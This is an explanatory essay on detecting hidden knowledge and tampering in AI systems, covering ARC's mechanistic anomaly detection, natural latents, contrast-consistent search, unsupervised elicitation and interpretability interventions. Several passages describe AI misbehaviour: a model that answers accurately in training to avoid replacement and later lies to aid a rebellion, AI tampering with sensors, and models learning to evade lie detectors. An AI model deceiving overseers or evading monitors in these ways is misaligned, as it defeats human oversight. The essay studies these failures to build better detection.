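
### What "explanation" has to mean

One explanation of the forecasts is that training made the predictor match what cameras show. This is true whether or not someone has tampered with the camera, so it can't distinguish the normal case from tampering. Christiano wants a mechanistic explanation, which shows how the numbers inside the network and the kind of inputs it receives produce this pattern of forecasts.

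Some explanations of a large network's behavior fall between proving that it will behave that way, which is probably too much to hope for, and observing the behavior on many inputs, which explains nothing. Christiano and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose that one neuron represents the diamond being in the room after 10 minutes, another represents it being there after 11, and the first is strongly connected to the second. This explains the predictor's forecast that the diamond will stay, and nobody has to run the whole network to see it.

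The Alignment Research Center hopes to make this precise with heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by presuming that things are independent until somebody points out a connection, and it may need revising when somebody points out another. For example, suppose that the diamond sits on a pressure plate. In a varied set of cases without tampering, the camera shows a diamond half the time and the plate registers its weight half the time. If the two were independent, both would happen in a quarter of cases. If both in fact happen in half, the extra quarter needs explaining, and the diamond's effect on both sensors explains it. (Christiano mentions causal scrubbing, a method from the research group Redwood Research, as another possible account of explanation.)

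An explanation also has to divide naturally into parts, like the terms of a sum. If people could divide it however they liked, they could always find a division that gave the verdict they wanted on a new case.

### When there are several normal causes

The diamond may have appeared safe for several normal reasons in the trusted cases, and a few of those cases may even have involved tampering that nobody noticed. Christiano's rule allows for both possibilities. The owners choose a small number ε that they believe is larger than the share of trusted cases with a bad cause. Any set of causes that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases might be the complete set of good causes. A new case passes only if every such set accounts for it.

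The table applies the rule to three invented vaults, with ε = 1%. The percentages are shares of the trusted cases.

| Vault | Nobody tried to steal it | A defence stopped the robber | Tampering | New case with a defence | New case with tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 9.8% | 0.2% | passes | flagged |
| B | 99.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% | flagged | flagged |
| C | 90% | 7% | 3% | passes | passes |

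In vault A, a set can reach 99% without tampering but not without the defence. In vault B, the absence of robbers is enough on its own, so under the rule a successful defence is as suspect as tampering. In vault C, the owners were wrong about ε, and no set reaches 99% without tampering, so tampering counts as normal.

Lewis thought that a term names nothing if several candidates fit its definition equally well. The owners don't have to choose between candidates, because they accept only what all of them include. This is sensible when a false alarm means giving up a plan and a missed theft means losing the diamond. But the rule can be so cautious that it flags an ordinary case. This would happen if a billion equally important mechanisms kept objects in place and ε were one in a billion, because any one of the mechanisms could be left out. Christiano expects these false alarms to be manageable.

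### Good plans that work for new reasons

He is more worried about cases like vault B. Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault in any trusted case. If the AI then invents a clever defence, the diamond will still be on camera, but for a new reason. The method may flag the defence, even though the owners built the vault to come up with defences. Vaniver, a reader of the Alignment Research Center's proposal, replied that in the typical important case people do want something done for unusual reasons.

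Part of Christiano's answer is that an AI could still do things no human understands, as long as the diamond ends up on camera by the usual mechanism. He also proposes a better description. With only one sensor, the owners could mean several points on the causal path by "the normal cause", such as the absence of robbers, the diamond's presence or the light entering the lens. The engineers had the same trouble deciding where "K" lay on the path from the oven to the activation.

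A second sensor helps the owners identify the diamond. Whether nobody comes or a defence stops the robber, the diamond is still there, and its presence affects both the camera and the pressure plate. A robber who tampers with both sensors produces the same readings without the diamond causing them. The owners can therefore try to identify the diamond's presence as the shared normal cause of the two readings.

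To do this, they require an explanation to account for each reading separately in the new case and for nearly all the agreement between the readings in the trusted cases. Among the explanations that meet both conditions, they look for the one that accounts for the least agreement in the new case. If the plan defends the diamond, any such explanation has to include the diamond's presence, which also accounts for the agreement. If the robber tampers with the sensors, an explanation can cover how he fooled the camera and how he fooled the plate, but leave out the fact that fooling both made them agree. This leaves the agreement unexplained, so the owners flag the plan. In 2022 the researchers had mostly set this idea aside until they had a settled account of explanation.

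### Bad causes that fit the description

The opposite error occurs if π is too loose. Suppose a glass copy of the right weight was already on the plate when the camera was switched on. It reflects light steadily and presses on the plate, so both readings have a single cause. If π requires only a stable, shiny object of a certain weight, the copy satisfies it. This is the qua problem again. The owners could ask about the object's history, as with the strawberry, but a predictor that can forecast the readings from shape and weight alone may contain nothing that distinguishes glass from diamond.

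Christiano also hopes to use the method on a model that deceives its trainers, such as one that chooses whatever outputs it expects to lead to the most paperclips. In training it predicts videos accurately, because otherwise the trainers would replace it. Once people rely on it, it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. If π is "it gives the answers that lead to the most paperclips", the false answers count as normal. He hopes for a finer explanation, in which the training answers vary with what the model represents as true and the later ones vary with its strategy. The method catches the deception only if π is fine enough to distinguish these two causes, but a π that is too fine would also flag the clever defence.

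### Experiments on measurement tampering

Nobody can yet produce explanations of this kind for a large network, so experimenters have tried using simpler signs of an abnormal cause. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four text datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether something happened. In the trusted examples, the measurements are always right. In the others, they are sometimes all positive when the true answer is no, a case called a "fake positive". The researchers trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried to get them to separate real positives from fake ones without showing them the true answers.

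| What the model has to judge | Measurements | Training examples | Fake positives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whether a short program leaves a "Diamond" object in a list | three printed outputs | 25,000 | 8% | four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| whether an AI in a story really makes its profit target | three checks by an auditor | 3,825 | 13% | three techniques beat the baselines |
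| whether a text meets a certain condition | three features of a rewritten text | 5,313 | 2% | two techniques beat the baselines |
| whether a function is correct | 5 to 10 test cases | 113,560 | 4.5% | no technique beat the baselines |

The researchers scored each technique by how often it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the diamond programs, the best technique scored 0.93. It relies on failed tampering, which often leaves the measurements in disagreement, as when someone hacks one camera but not the other. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to recognise such cases, and hoped successful tampering would look similar inside the model. This technique describes the abnormal cause, tampering, by what happens when it fails, and doesn't describe the normal cause. It also can't distinguish an AI that tampers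 with the sensors from one that protects them against somebody else's tampering.

A second probe scored 0.91 by learning to tell trusted positives from the rest, on the assumption that fake ones look stranger.

The technique closest to Christiano's idea scored 0.89. It trains the model to predict whether all the measurements will be positive, but excludes the untrusted examples in which they all are. This is meant to make the prediction depend on the diamond rather than on signs of tampering. But the technique scored 0.90 without another part of the procedure that its rationale required, so Roger and colleagues doubt that it works for the reason they had in mind.

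The stories show how trusted cases can mislead. Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. They had picked up on something that went with success in the trusted stories and with fakery in the others. None of the four collections tests what happens when an AI tries to avoid detection, because the tampering was written into the examples in advance.

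*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports a later trial on models deliberately made to behave oddly. The researchers tried many ways of using a model's internal features to flag cases that differed substantially from those in training. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but the success was not general.

### Progress on explanations

The Alignment Research Center has worked on the explanations themselves. In 2025 it adopted a narrower goal, described in *Competing with sampling*, of beating random sampling at estimating what a network will output. Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. The researchers conjecture that whenever sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that analyses the network's structure can do at least as well. The talk *Low probability estimation* calls this the "matching sampling principle"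 and suggests that it could formally define what it means to understand a network's mechanism.

In 2026, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported results for small networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. Its best algorithms estimated the average output more accurately than sampling did for the same amount of computation, over budgets that differed by a factor of up to ten million. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage was greater for rare outputs, because a thousand samples reveal almost nothing about an event that happens once in a million runs.

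These networks had random weights, so they had not learned anything. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes handling trained networks as essential for practical use and still in progress. Current methods are far from achieving this. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano notes that we can give GPT-5.6 randomly generated maths problems and count how many it solves, but nobody can predict the score by analysing how the model works. To use his method, the owners of the vault would need such an analysis of their predictor, detailed enough to show where the diamond enters its computation.

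## When a description provably picks out a single variable

The vault's owners could describe the diamond's presence as whatever normally makes the camera and the pressure plate agree. On Lewis's account, a name defined by this description refers to something only if exactly one thing fits the description. John Wentworth and David Lorell have proved that, under certain conditions, only one variable can fit a description of roughly this kind. Their result is relevant to a problem Wentworth had raised earlier about what people's wishes refer to.

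### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argues that most of what people care about, such as friends, trees and cars, is inferred from what they see and hear. For example, a person who wants her friends to be happy cares about her friends, not about the pattern of light that reaches her eyes. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its data but that nobody observes directly. In these terms, human values are a function of the latent variables in people's own models of the world.

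People also want these things to be true, not just to believe they are. Someone may hope a man who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even if she will never find out. An AI that learned only from people's judgments could miss this. Wentworth imagines one that shows people pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They give low ranks to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, but don't notice the killings in worlds where no news got out. The AI might conclude that people prefer massacres to be secret.

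So the AI has to aim at the things themselves, but its model may have no variable for them. Suppose someone cares about the happiness of ghosts. The AI will make bad predictions if it adopts her model of the world, but its own model contains nothing for "the happiness of ghosts" to refer to. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and to define "correspond". It is much like ontology identification, with more attention to the possibility that nothing corresponds.

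Wentworth thinks at least some variables have a counterpart. An alien with a very different model of the world could still notice that trees resemble each other, and that examining one tree gives it information about the rest.

### Two conditions on a variable

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of their environment, X₁ and X₂, but may use completely different latent variables. For example, Alice might treat a list of numbers as rolls of a loaded die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

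She can be sure of this if her variable, Λ, meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. That is, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ. That is, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close. We can measure it in any fair-sized chunk of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the motions of the molecules in one chunk from those in a distant chunk.

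Bob's variable, M, has to meet only the mediation condition, but that is enough for it to determine Λ. For any given value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. They are also always equal, because both are Λ. Two quantities can be independent and always equal only if neither varies, so there is only one value of Λ for each value of M.

If Bob's variable also meets the redundancy condition, the same argument works in the other direction, and each variable is a function of the other. So, apart from relabelling, at most one variable fits the description "what makes X₁ and X₂ independent and can be recovered from either", and there may be none.

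Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, among variables that meet the mediation condition, only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob may use any variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent. He could use X₁ itself, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by being told X₁ again. He could also use X₂, for the same reason. So for Alice's variable to be a function of whatever Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

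Real data rarely meet the conditions exactly, so there is also an approximate version, with errors measured in bits. One bit is our uncertainty about the flip of a fair coin. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still give about each other once we know M, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Λ that either part alone can leave. Then someone who knows M has this much uncertainty about Λ:

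H(Λ | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

### A coin flipped 1,000 times

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability p, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. Given p, the two halves are independent, so p meets the mediation condition. The share of heads in either half estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/500), or about 0.022 when p is one half.

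Bob's network may contain nothing that anyone would label "p", but suppose that some of its activations make the two halves independent. Given those activations, knowing the share of heads in one half doesn't help predict the share in the other. But the two shares are nearly always close, so the activations must almost determine both, typically to within two or three percentage points. Anyone who could read the activations could estimate Alice's p about as accurately.

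Wentworth and Lorell calculate the uncertainty in bits for two batches of 1,000 flips and a cruder variable, roughly whether the first batch had more heads or tails. The second batch nearly always determines this variable, unless p is very close to one half. On average it leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty. We should expect about this much, since p falls within 0.03 of one half about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then close to one bit. The general formula puts Bob's uncertainty at no more than 0.12 bits. We can halve that figure because the first batch determines the variable exactly and contributes no error. For batches of 500, the second batch leaves about 0.08 bits.

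The exact value of p is harder to share. Someone who has seen 500 flips can estimate it with a standard error of 0.022, and another 500 flips reduce this to 0.016. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* points out that doubling the data adds about half a bit of information about p, however long the runs are, so p never quite meets the redundancy condition. "Mostly heads" comes much closer but does badly on mediation, because it doesn't distinguish a coin that lands heads 60% of the time from one that does so 90% of the time. The two halves, of 500 flips each, share about 3.4 bits of information, and "mostly heads" leaves about 2.5 of those bits unexplained.

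### When two observers only nearly agree

A little noise can destroy an exact natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* gives an example, restated here with two sensors that record the same flip of a fair coin. The sensors share one bit, and the result of the flip is a natural latent. If the second sensor instead outputs a random result 1% of the time, the sensors still share 0.955 bits, but only a constant can be worked out with certainty from either one alone. In practice, we therefore need the approximate version.

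That version still assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes what can happen when their predictions differ slightly. A channel takes in a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise, and each gives the other's view a chance of 1 in 2⁵⁰. For Alice, the million-bit message is approximately a natural latent. Bob needs no latent variable, since he expects input and output to be independent. Their latent variables have nothing in common, even though about 50 bits of evidence, far fewer than the million in the message, would convert either of them to the other's view.

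One reader replied that this is how it should be, because a single paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how researchers divide up their subject. That seems right, but it doesn't help an overseer whose AI knows of an experiment she hasn't heard of. A more stable way of constructing the latent variables has a proven limit on how far they can differ, but the limit gets looser as the number of observed parts grows.

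### Hidden variables that the data leave open

Even when the theorem applies exactly, it fixes a variable only up to relabelling. For a yes-or-no variable, "yes" and "no" might be swapped, and one known case would settle which is which. The problem is worse if X₁ and X₂ share more than one thing.

Suppose that each battery cell has two independent hidden properties, a and b, and that either half of the test log reveals both. If each property follows a standard bell curve, a plot of a against b for many cells is a round cloud of points. Rotating each point about the centre through an angle that depends on its distance from the centre leaves the cloud looking the same, so the new coordinates, a′ and b′, are also independent and also follow bell curves. Together they carry the same information as a and b, so if the pair (a, b) is a natural latent, so is (a′, b′). But a′ by itself is a mixture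 of a and b that chemists would not want to name.

The stirred cloud illustrates a general result about independent component analysis, a family of methods for recovering independent hidden variables s from data x = f(s), where f is an unknown, reversible function. Such a model is identifiable if unlimited data would settle what f is. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) credits Hyvärinen and Pajunen with showing in 1999 that the model is not identifiable when f can be nonlinear. Infinitely many solutions, with no simple relation to each other, predict the same data, so more data of the same kind would not help.

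Researchers have found ways round this by making further assumptions, such as that the hidden variables change over time in certain ways, or that they are independent given something else we can observe, like the temperature of the oven. Suppose that a varies more from cell to cell when the oven is hot, while b does not. The cloud for hot days is then stretched sideways, and stirring it would change its shape, so the engineers can rule out a′ and b′. They can do this without knowing what a is, as long as they are right that the hidden properties are still independent at each temperature.

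### Answers that are true under some interpretation

An overseer might try to narrow the possibilities by requiring a reporter's answers to be true. The answers are supposed to describe what the predictor represents, so whether they are true depends on which parts of the predictor the words stand for. We can think of the reporter as having a dictionary that matches words such as "diamond" to those parts.

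This requirement is weak. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation. If the predictor is large enough, a reporter can therefore look for a dictionary that makes all the training answers true. It might match "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs and adjust the other words to fit. Similarly, an unlabeled diagram of the sun and planets could pass for a diagram of an atom.

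A scrambled dictionary would do no harm if it always led to the right answer, since the owner of the vault only wants to know whether the diamond is there. But a reporter could also give the answer a person would give, as a human simulator does, and then make up a dictionary under which that answer is true. More training questions would not expose it, because it could make up a new dictionary for each one. The owner could insist on a single short dictionary, but then she would be relying on simplicity again, and the simplest reporter may be a human simulator.

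The conditions for a natural latent partly answer this argument, because they restrict what a word can stand for. In a scrambled dictionary, most words would stand for something that either doesn't make two parts of the world independent or can't be recovered from both. Another suggestion resembles Kripke's account of names. Researchers could watch the predictor as it trains, record when each representation first appears and what it stands for, and keep that interpretation, much as "Neptune" has kept the referent it acquired in 1846. But they would have to understand the representation when it appeared.

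### Whether the conditions help with K

The two conditions don't mention anybody's concepts, so a property that nobody grasps could meet them. Suppose the engineers send July's cells to another factory for a second test, and the material condition and bench 4 no longer coincide among these cells. The material condition affects both tests, while bench 4 affects only the first. If the tests have nothing else in common, then "whatever makes the two tests independent and shows up in each" picks out the material condition. This description excludes the bench even if no engineer has ever thought of it. That is an advantage over moving cells between benches to test a suspicion, which requires someone to suspect the bench first.

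The same procedure would have failed on the original 10,000 cells, because the theorem treats two properties that always go together as a single variable. Even for July's cells, the tests probably share other things, such as cell size and electrode supplier. The natural latent would then be all of these together, with K only one part of it. Words like "tree" and "car" raise a similar difficulty. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that they will need structures built from several latent variables, each natural over different parts of the world.

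The theorem is also of limited use to the engineers. If K is a natural latent in the network's model, then K is a function of any variable in the engineers' model that makes the two tests independent. The log of the first test is already such a variable, so the engineers learn only that K can be computed from that log. They already knew this, because the network computes K from it.

The vault is harder still. When a robber fools the camera, nobody can tell from the picture that the diamond has gone, so the diamond's presence fails the redundancy condition. In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader makes the general point that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to determining. The theorem's assumption that the owners and the predictor expect the same observations fails too. The owners need a reporter because the predictor can foresee things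 that they can't. If the robber attacks through the transistors, for example, the predictor expects the camera to go on showing a diamond whatever the pressure plate registers, while the owners expect the camera and the plate to agree.

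## What such descriptions have picked out in real language models

The vault is imaginary, but researchers have tried similar descriptions on real language models. These models write falsehoods for many reasons, including that they have learned to imitate people who believe those falsehoods. If a model's activations still contain a feature that tracks which sentences are true, people could use that feature to tell whether a sentence is true and ignore what the model writes. Nobody knows in advance what the feature looks like, so researchers have to find it by description.

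### Describing truth by its consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from a fact about truth that they could use without knowing any answers. A statement and its negation can't both be true, and one of them must be. They looked for a direction in activation space that behaves in the same way, and called the method contrast-consistent search. It works like this:

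1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average for all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and do the same for the "No" statements, so that the search doesn't simply find the difference between the two words.
4. Look for a direction, and a way of turning positions along it into probabilities, that makes the loss below as small as possible.

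If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" statement and p⁻ the probability for the "No" statement, the loss for one question is

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalises indecision. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to one, but their loss is 0.25. The loss is zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

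One reference-fixing description is "the direction along which a statement and its negation get confident probabilities that add up to one". A computer can apply it without being given the right answers.

On ten sets of questions, averaged over five models, the method gave the right answer 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one answer, and a probe trained on the right answers was right 83.7% of the time. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. One model's own accuracy then fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy stayed about the same (82.1% before and 83.8% after).

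Even when the search finds a suitable direction, the loss doesn't determine which end means "true". For the reported scores, the researchers tried each end as "true" and kept the better result, which requires knowing the right answers. They suggest that statements of the form "A and B" could identify the "true" end without any answers, presumably because such a statement is true less often than A or B alone.

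### Other things that are consistent

Burns and colleagues expected few other features to be consistent in this way. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that the formula does not favour truth at all. Suppose we toss a coin for each question. On heads, we give the "Yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "No" statement 0, and on tails we do the reverse. The loss is zero for every question, however the coins land. With 600 questions, 2^600 different assignments satisfy the formula perfectly, so by Lewis's standard a name defined by the formula alone would name nothing.

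They also prove that, whatever probabilities the search has found, we can reverse the answers to any of the questions without changing the score on a slightly corrected version of the loss. To reverse an answer, we replace each probability with one minus itself, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a gap between these proofs and practice. The search considers only probabilities that come from a single direction, so it may never find a random division of the questions. But if there are fewer questions than numbers in an activation, some direction will usually fit any division of those questions, though that direction would be useless for new ones. What the search finds in practice therefore depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

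To see which features those are, the researchers added some to the prompts. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and looked for the direction that distinguished positive reviews from negative ones. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, the method did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. In many runs it instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

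A more realistic version of the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again chosen at random. The method now seemed to track Alice's opinion instead of the review, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that the results fit equally well with a feature for whether Alice's word matches the word at the end of the prompt. They had shown that the description picked out a proxy, but they could not tell which one.

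In another experiment, the prompt only implied what Alice would say. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. For new texts about companies, almost half the runs gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. These runs did well on other topics and differed from the successful runs only in their random starting points.

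According to Farquhar and colleagues, the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have objected more generally that the consistency of knowledge does not guarantee that a method has identified truth. Consistency checks on a reporter's answers have the same weakness, because a false account of the world can be consistent.

Representing what a political party believes also helps a language model predict what a party member will write next. So features for what some group of people would say, much like a human simulator, may be a normal part of these models. Burns has suggested that there might be only a few such features, in which case people could list them and work out which one is the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, for different cultures, superstitions and famous people. Even with a short list, the overseer would have to choose between features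 that disagree, and the disagreements that matter most are about questions she can't check.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the assumption that failed. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the statements, which is their last word. The search then finds the next most prominent difference, which need not be knowledge. Newer lie detectors seem to have similar trouble, since *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) is subtitled "Role-Play Failures and Spurious Correlations". *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) recommends using its own readout only as one signal among several, and reports that a model can learn to evade it.

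### Letting the model decide which labels belong together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a description that draws on much more of what a model has learned. Suppose they want to label 2,560 proposed solutions to maths problems as true or false. They look for a set of labels in which a pretrained model, one that has only learned to predict text, can predict each label from all the others:

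score = α × Σ log P(label i | example i, all the other labelled examples) − contradictions

The number α sets how much predictability counts. Labels contradict each other if, for example, two different answers to one problem are both labelled true. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search could label everything "true", since every label would then be easy to predict.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests, and the reverse of each. Of the 16 ways to label these claims, 4 avoid contradictions. One of these favours honesty and cheating, and another favours lying and correct code, but both make the labels hard to predict from each other. The remaining two are the set that favours honesty and correct code, and its exact opposite. The model gives the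 set favouring honesty a higher probability because it has learned how people use "harmless", so this method can also determine which label means "true".

Nobody could score every possible set of labels for thousands of examples, so the search starts with about eight random labels, then adds others one at a time and revises earlier ones as it goes. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

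| Task | Labels found by the search | Labels supplied by people or the benchmark | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| judging solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | no figure |

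People identified the author's gender correctly for only 60% of the blog posts, so the method succeeded with a property people are bad at recognising. But people understand what it means for a man to have written a post, and the researchers could check the answers because the bloggers had given their gender.

The researchers also designed a task that they expected the method to fail. They decided to prefer poems that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing. The model can presumably recognise a mention of the sun easily, but the word "better" did not indicate that property. The method works only if the property is salient, meaning that it readily becomes prominent when the model processes the task. If the engineers asked a language model which cells "have K", the search would probably find whichever way of sorting cells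 was most salient, and we have no reason to expect that to be the material condition.

Even when the method scores well, it may pick out the model's own version of the intended property. In one comparison, Wen and colleagues added random errors to the correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as the labels from the search. The labels from the search still gave better results, and the researchers suspect this is because those labels fit the model's understanding of the task. This is encouraging if the model's understanding is good, but it would also mean that the remaining errors follow a pattern, as they would if the labels tracked a proxy. The researchers accept that people would still have to check whether a model interprets an instruction as intended.

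*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It counts a set of answers as coherent if the pretrained model gives the whole set a high probability, which is equivalent to the set having a short description in a code based on the model's predictions. So the method resembles "the simplest reporter that gets the checkable cases right", except that simplicity is measured by the model's predictions. If the model was trained mostly on human writing, the answers a person would give might well be simpler by this measure than the true ones.

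### A method that needs the answer first

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, try to improve on contrast-consistent search by testing what causes a model's answers. Their method has three stages:

1. Locate: run the model on a question followed by each possible answer, and find the features that differ most between the correct answer and the others.
2. Verify: keep those features that make the correct answer more likely when someone strengthens them.
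3. Elicit: strengthen these features and record the model's new answer.

The reported average accuracy is 84.7%, compared with 78.5% for contrast-consistent search. But the method needs the correct answer from the start, so an overseer can use it only when they already know the answer and don't need the method.

The scores also don't show that the model knew the answers. The method strengthens features because they make the correct answer more likely, and then counts it as a success if the model gives that answer. If we told the method that the capital of Australia is Sydney, it would instead strengthen features that make "Sydney" more likely. If the model then said "Sydney", we would hardly conclude that it had believed this all along. Running the method on wrong answers and counting how often the model gives them would show how much of the 84.7% comes from strengthening features chosen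 to produce a given answer.

The figures are also inconsistent. The six results in the main comparison average 83.4% for MechELK and 74.0% for contrast-consistent search, but the paper reports different averages. Park and colleagues say that the method produces 34% fewer false positives than an ordinary probe, but the rates they give, 28.4% and 12.7%, imply a 55% reduction. They also credit contrast-consistent search to a later paper by other researchers. Testing whether a feature affects the answer is still a good idea, as long as the test doesn't depend on knowing the answer.

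### Reading a feature and changing it

Decoding a property from a model's activations with a probe doesn't show that the model uses the property. Suppose the engineers train a probe to read the date of each test from the battery model's activations, and the probe is right every time. The model's predictions might still be the same if the activations contained no information about the date.

To find out whether the model uses the feature, the engineers have to intervene, which means changing the feature inside the network while it is running and seeing what happens to the output. There are several ways to do this:

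- Ablation removes the feature.
- Steering strengthens or weakens it.
- A swap replaces it with the feature for something else, such as a different date.
- Clamping holds it at its original value while the researcher changes something else, to test whether the effect of the other change depends on it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, applies these tests to features that a model can put into words. The experiments mostly use Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers look for the direction in which a small push would most increase the model's tendency to say that word, immediately or later in the text. They average over a thousand texts so that the direction for "spider", for example, reflects a general readiness to say the word rather than the role of spiders in one sentence. They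 call the technique the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of such small effects.

Like contrast-consistent search, the lens picks out directions by description, in this case by their effects on the model's output. In one test, Claude completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer, but the lens shows the spider direction active partway through the network. Swapping it for the ant direction changes Claude's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

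Swapping the animal took effect earlier than swapping the number, by about 17% of the network's depth, so Claude seems to represent the animal before it works out the number of legs. If the spider direction simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Other tests distinguish information the lens can detect from information the model uses. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all four tasks.

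| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| name the language | "French" |
| name a famous author in that language | Victor Hugo, not Gabriel García Márquez |
| continue the passage | fluent Spanish, as before |
| say whether the passage changes language, after someone has inserted a French sentence | "yes", as before |

Claude used the feature to answer questions about the language but not to write in it or to detect a change. To continue in Spanish, it must rely on some other representation of the same fact. An overseer who looked for "the feature the model uses to represent the language" would therefore wrongly assume that there is only one.

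A model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. Given text with lines of a fixed width, Claude breaks new lines in about the right place, but no numbers appear in the lens. When the researchers ask Claude how long a line is, numbers do appear, and it answers 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changes this answer to 65 but doesn't affect where Claude breaks its lines.

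The features that the lens reads make up only a small part of what the model represents. The researchers recorded how Claude's activations changed when someone asked about a concept, and split this change into a part explained by the lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically made up 6 to 7% of the variation. Yet when Claude had to name something it was thinking of, swapping that part for another concept's brought the new concept into its five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. A probe could easily detect a concept in the remainder and be little help in predicting what Claude would report.

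The work is less helpful with properties that have no name. The lens has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so "prompt injection", a type of attack on language models, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. Something like K might show up as loosely related words or not at all. The lens sometimes produces lists of words that the researchers can't interpret, and they don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or real content that they fail to recognise. The readout for a property that no human grasps might look much the same. Training a new word into the model, as Hewitt and colleagues did with Gemma, would give people a name for the property, but they would first need examples of it.

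### When every causal story fits

To intervene on a feature, researchers need a mapping that specifies which part of the activations to change. The Jacobian lens fixes one direction for each word in advance. But researchers often want to test a whole account of how a network reaches its answers, such as "it works out the animal and then looks up the number of legs", and they may choose the mapping to suit the account. The account is a causal abstraction of the network if, under some mapping from the network's activations to the account's steps, every intervention has the effect the account predicts.

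In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues prove that this requirement rules out almost nothing if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. Under fairly mild assumptions, some mapping then fits any network to any algorithm. They also found mappings with perfect scores for language models with random weights, which could not do the task the algorithm describes.

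Suppose a battery model has a single activation, which takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four cells, and the model predicts failure if the value is 1 or 2. Someone claims that the model checks whether a cell's serial number is odd and whether the factory made the cell on a weekday, and that it predicts failure if exactly one of these is true.

| Cell | Activation | Odd serial number | Made on a weekday | Prediction |
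|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | no | yes | fails |
| B | 2 | yes | no | fails |
| C | 3 | no | no | sound |
| D | 4 | yes | yes | sound |

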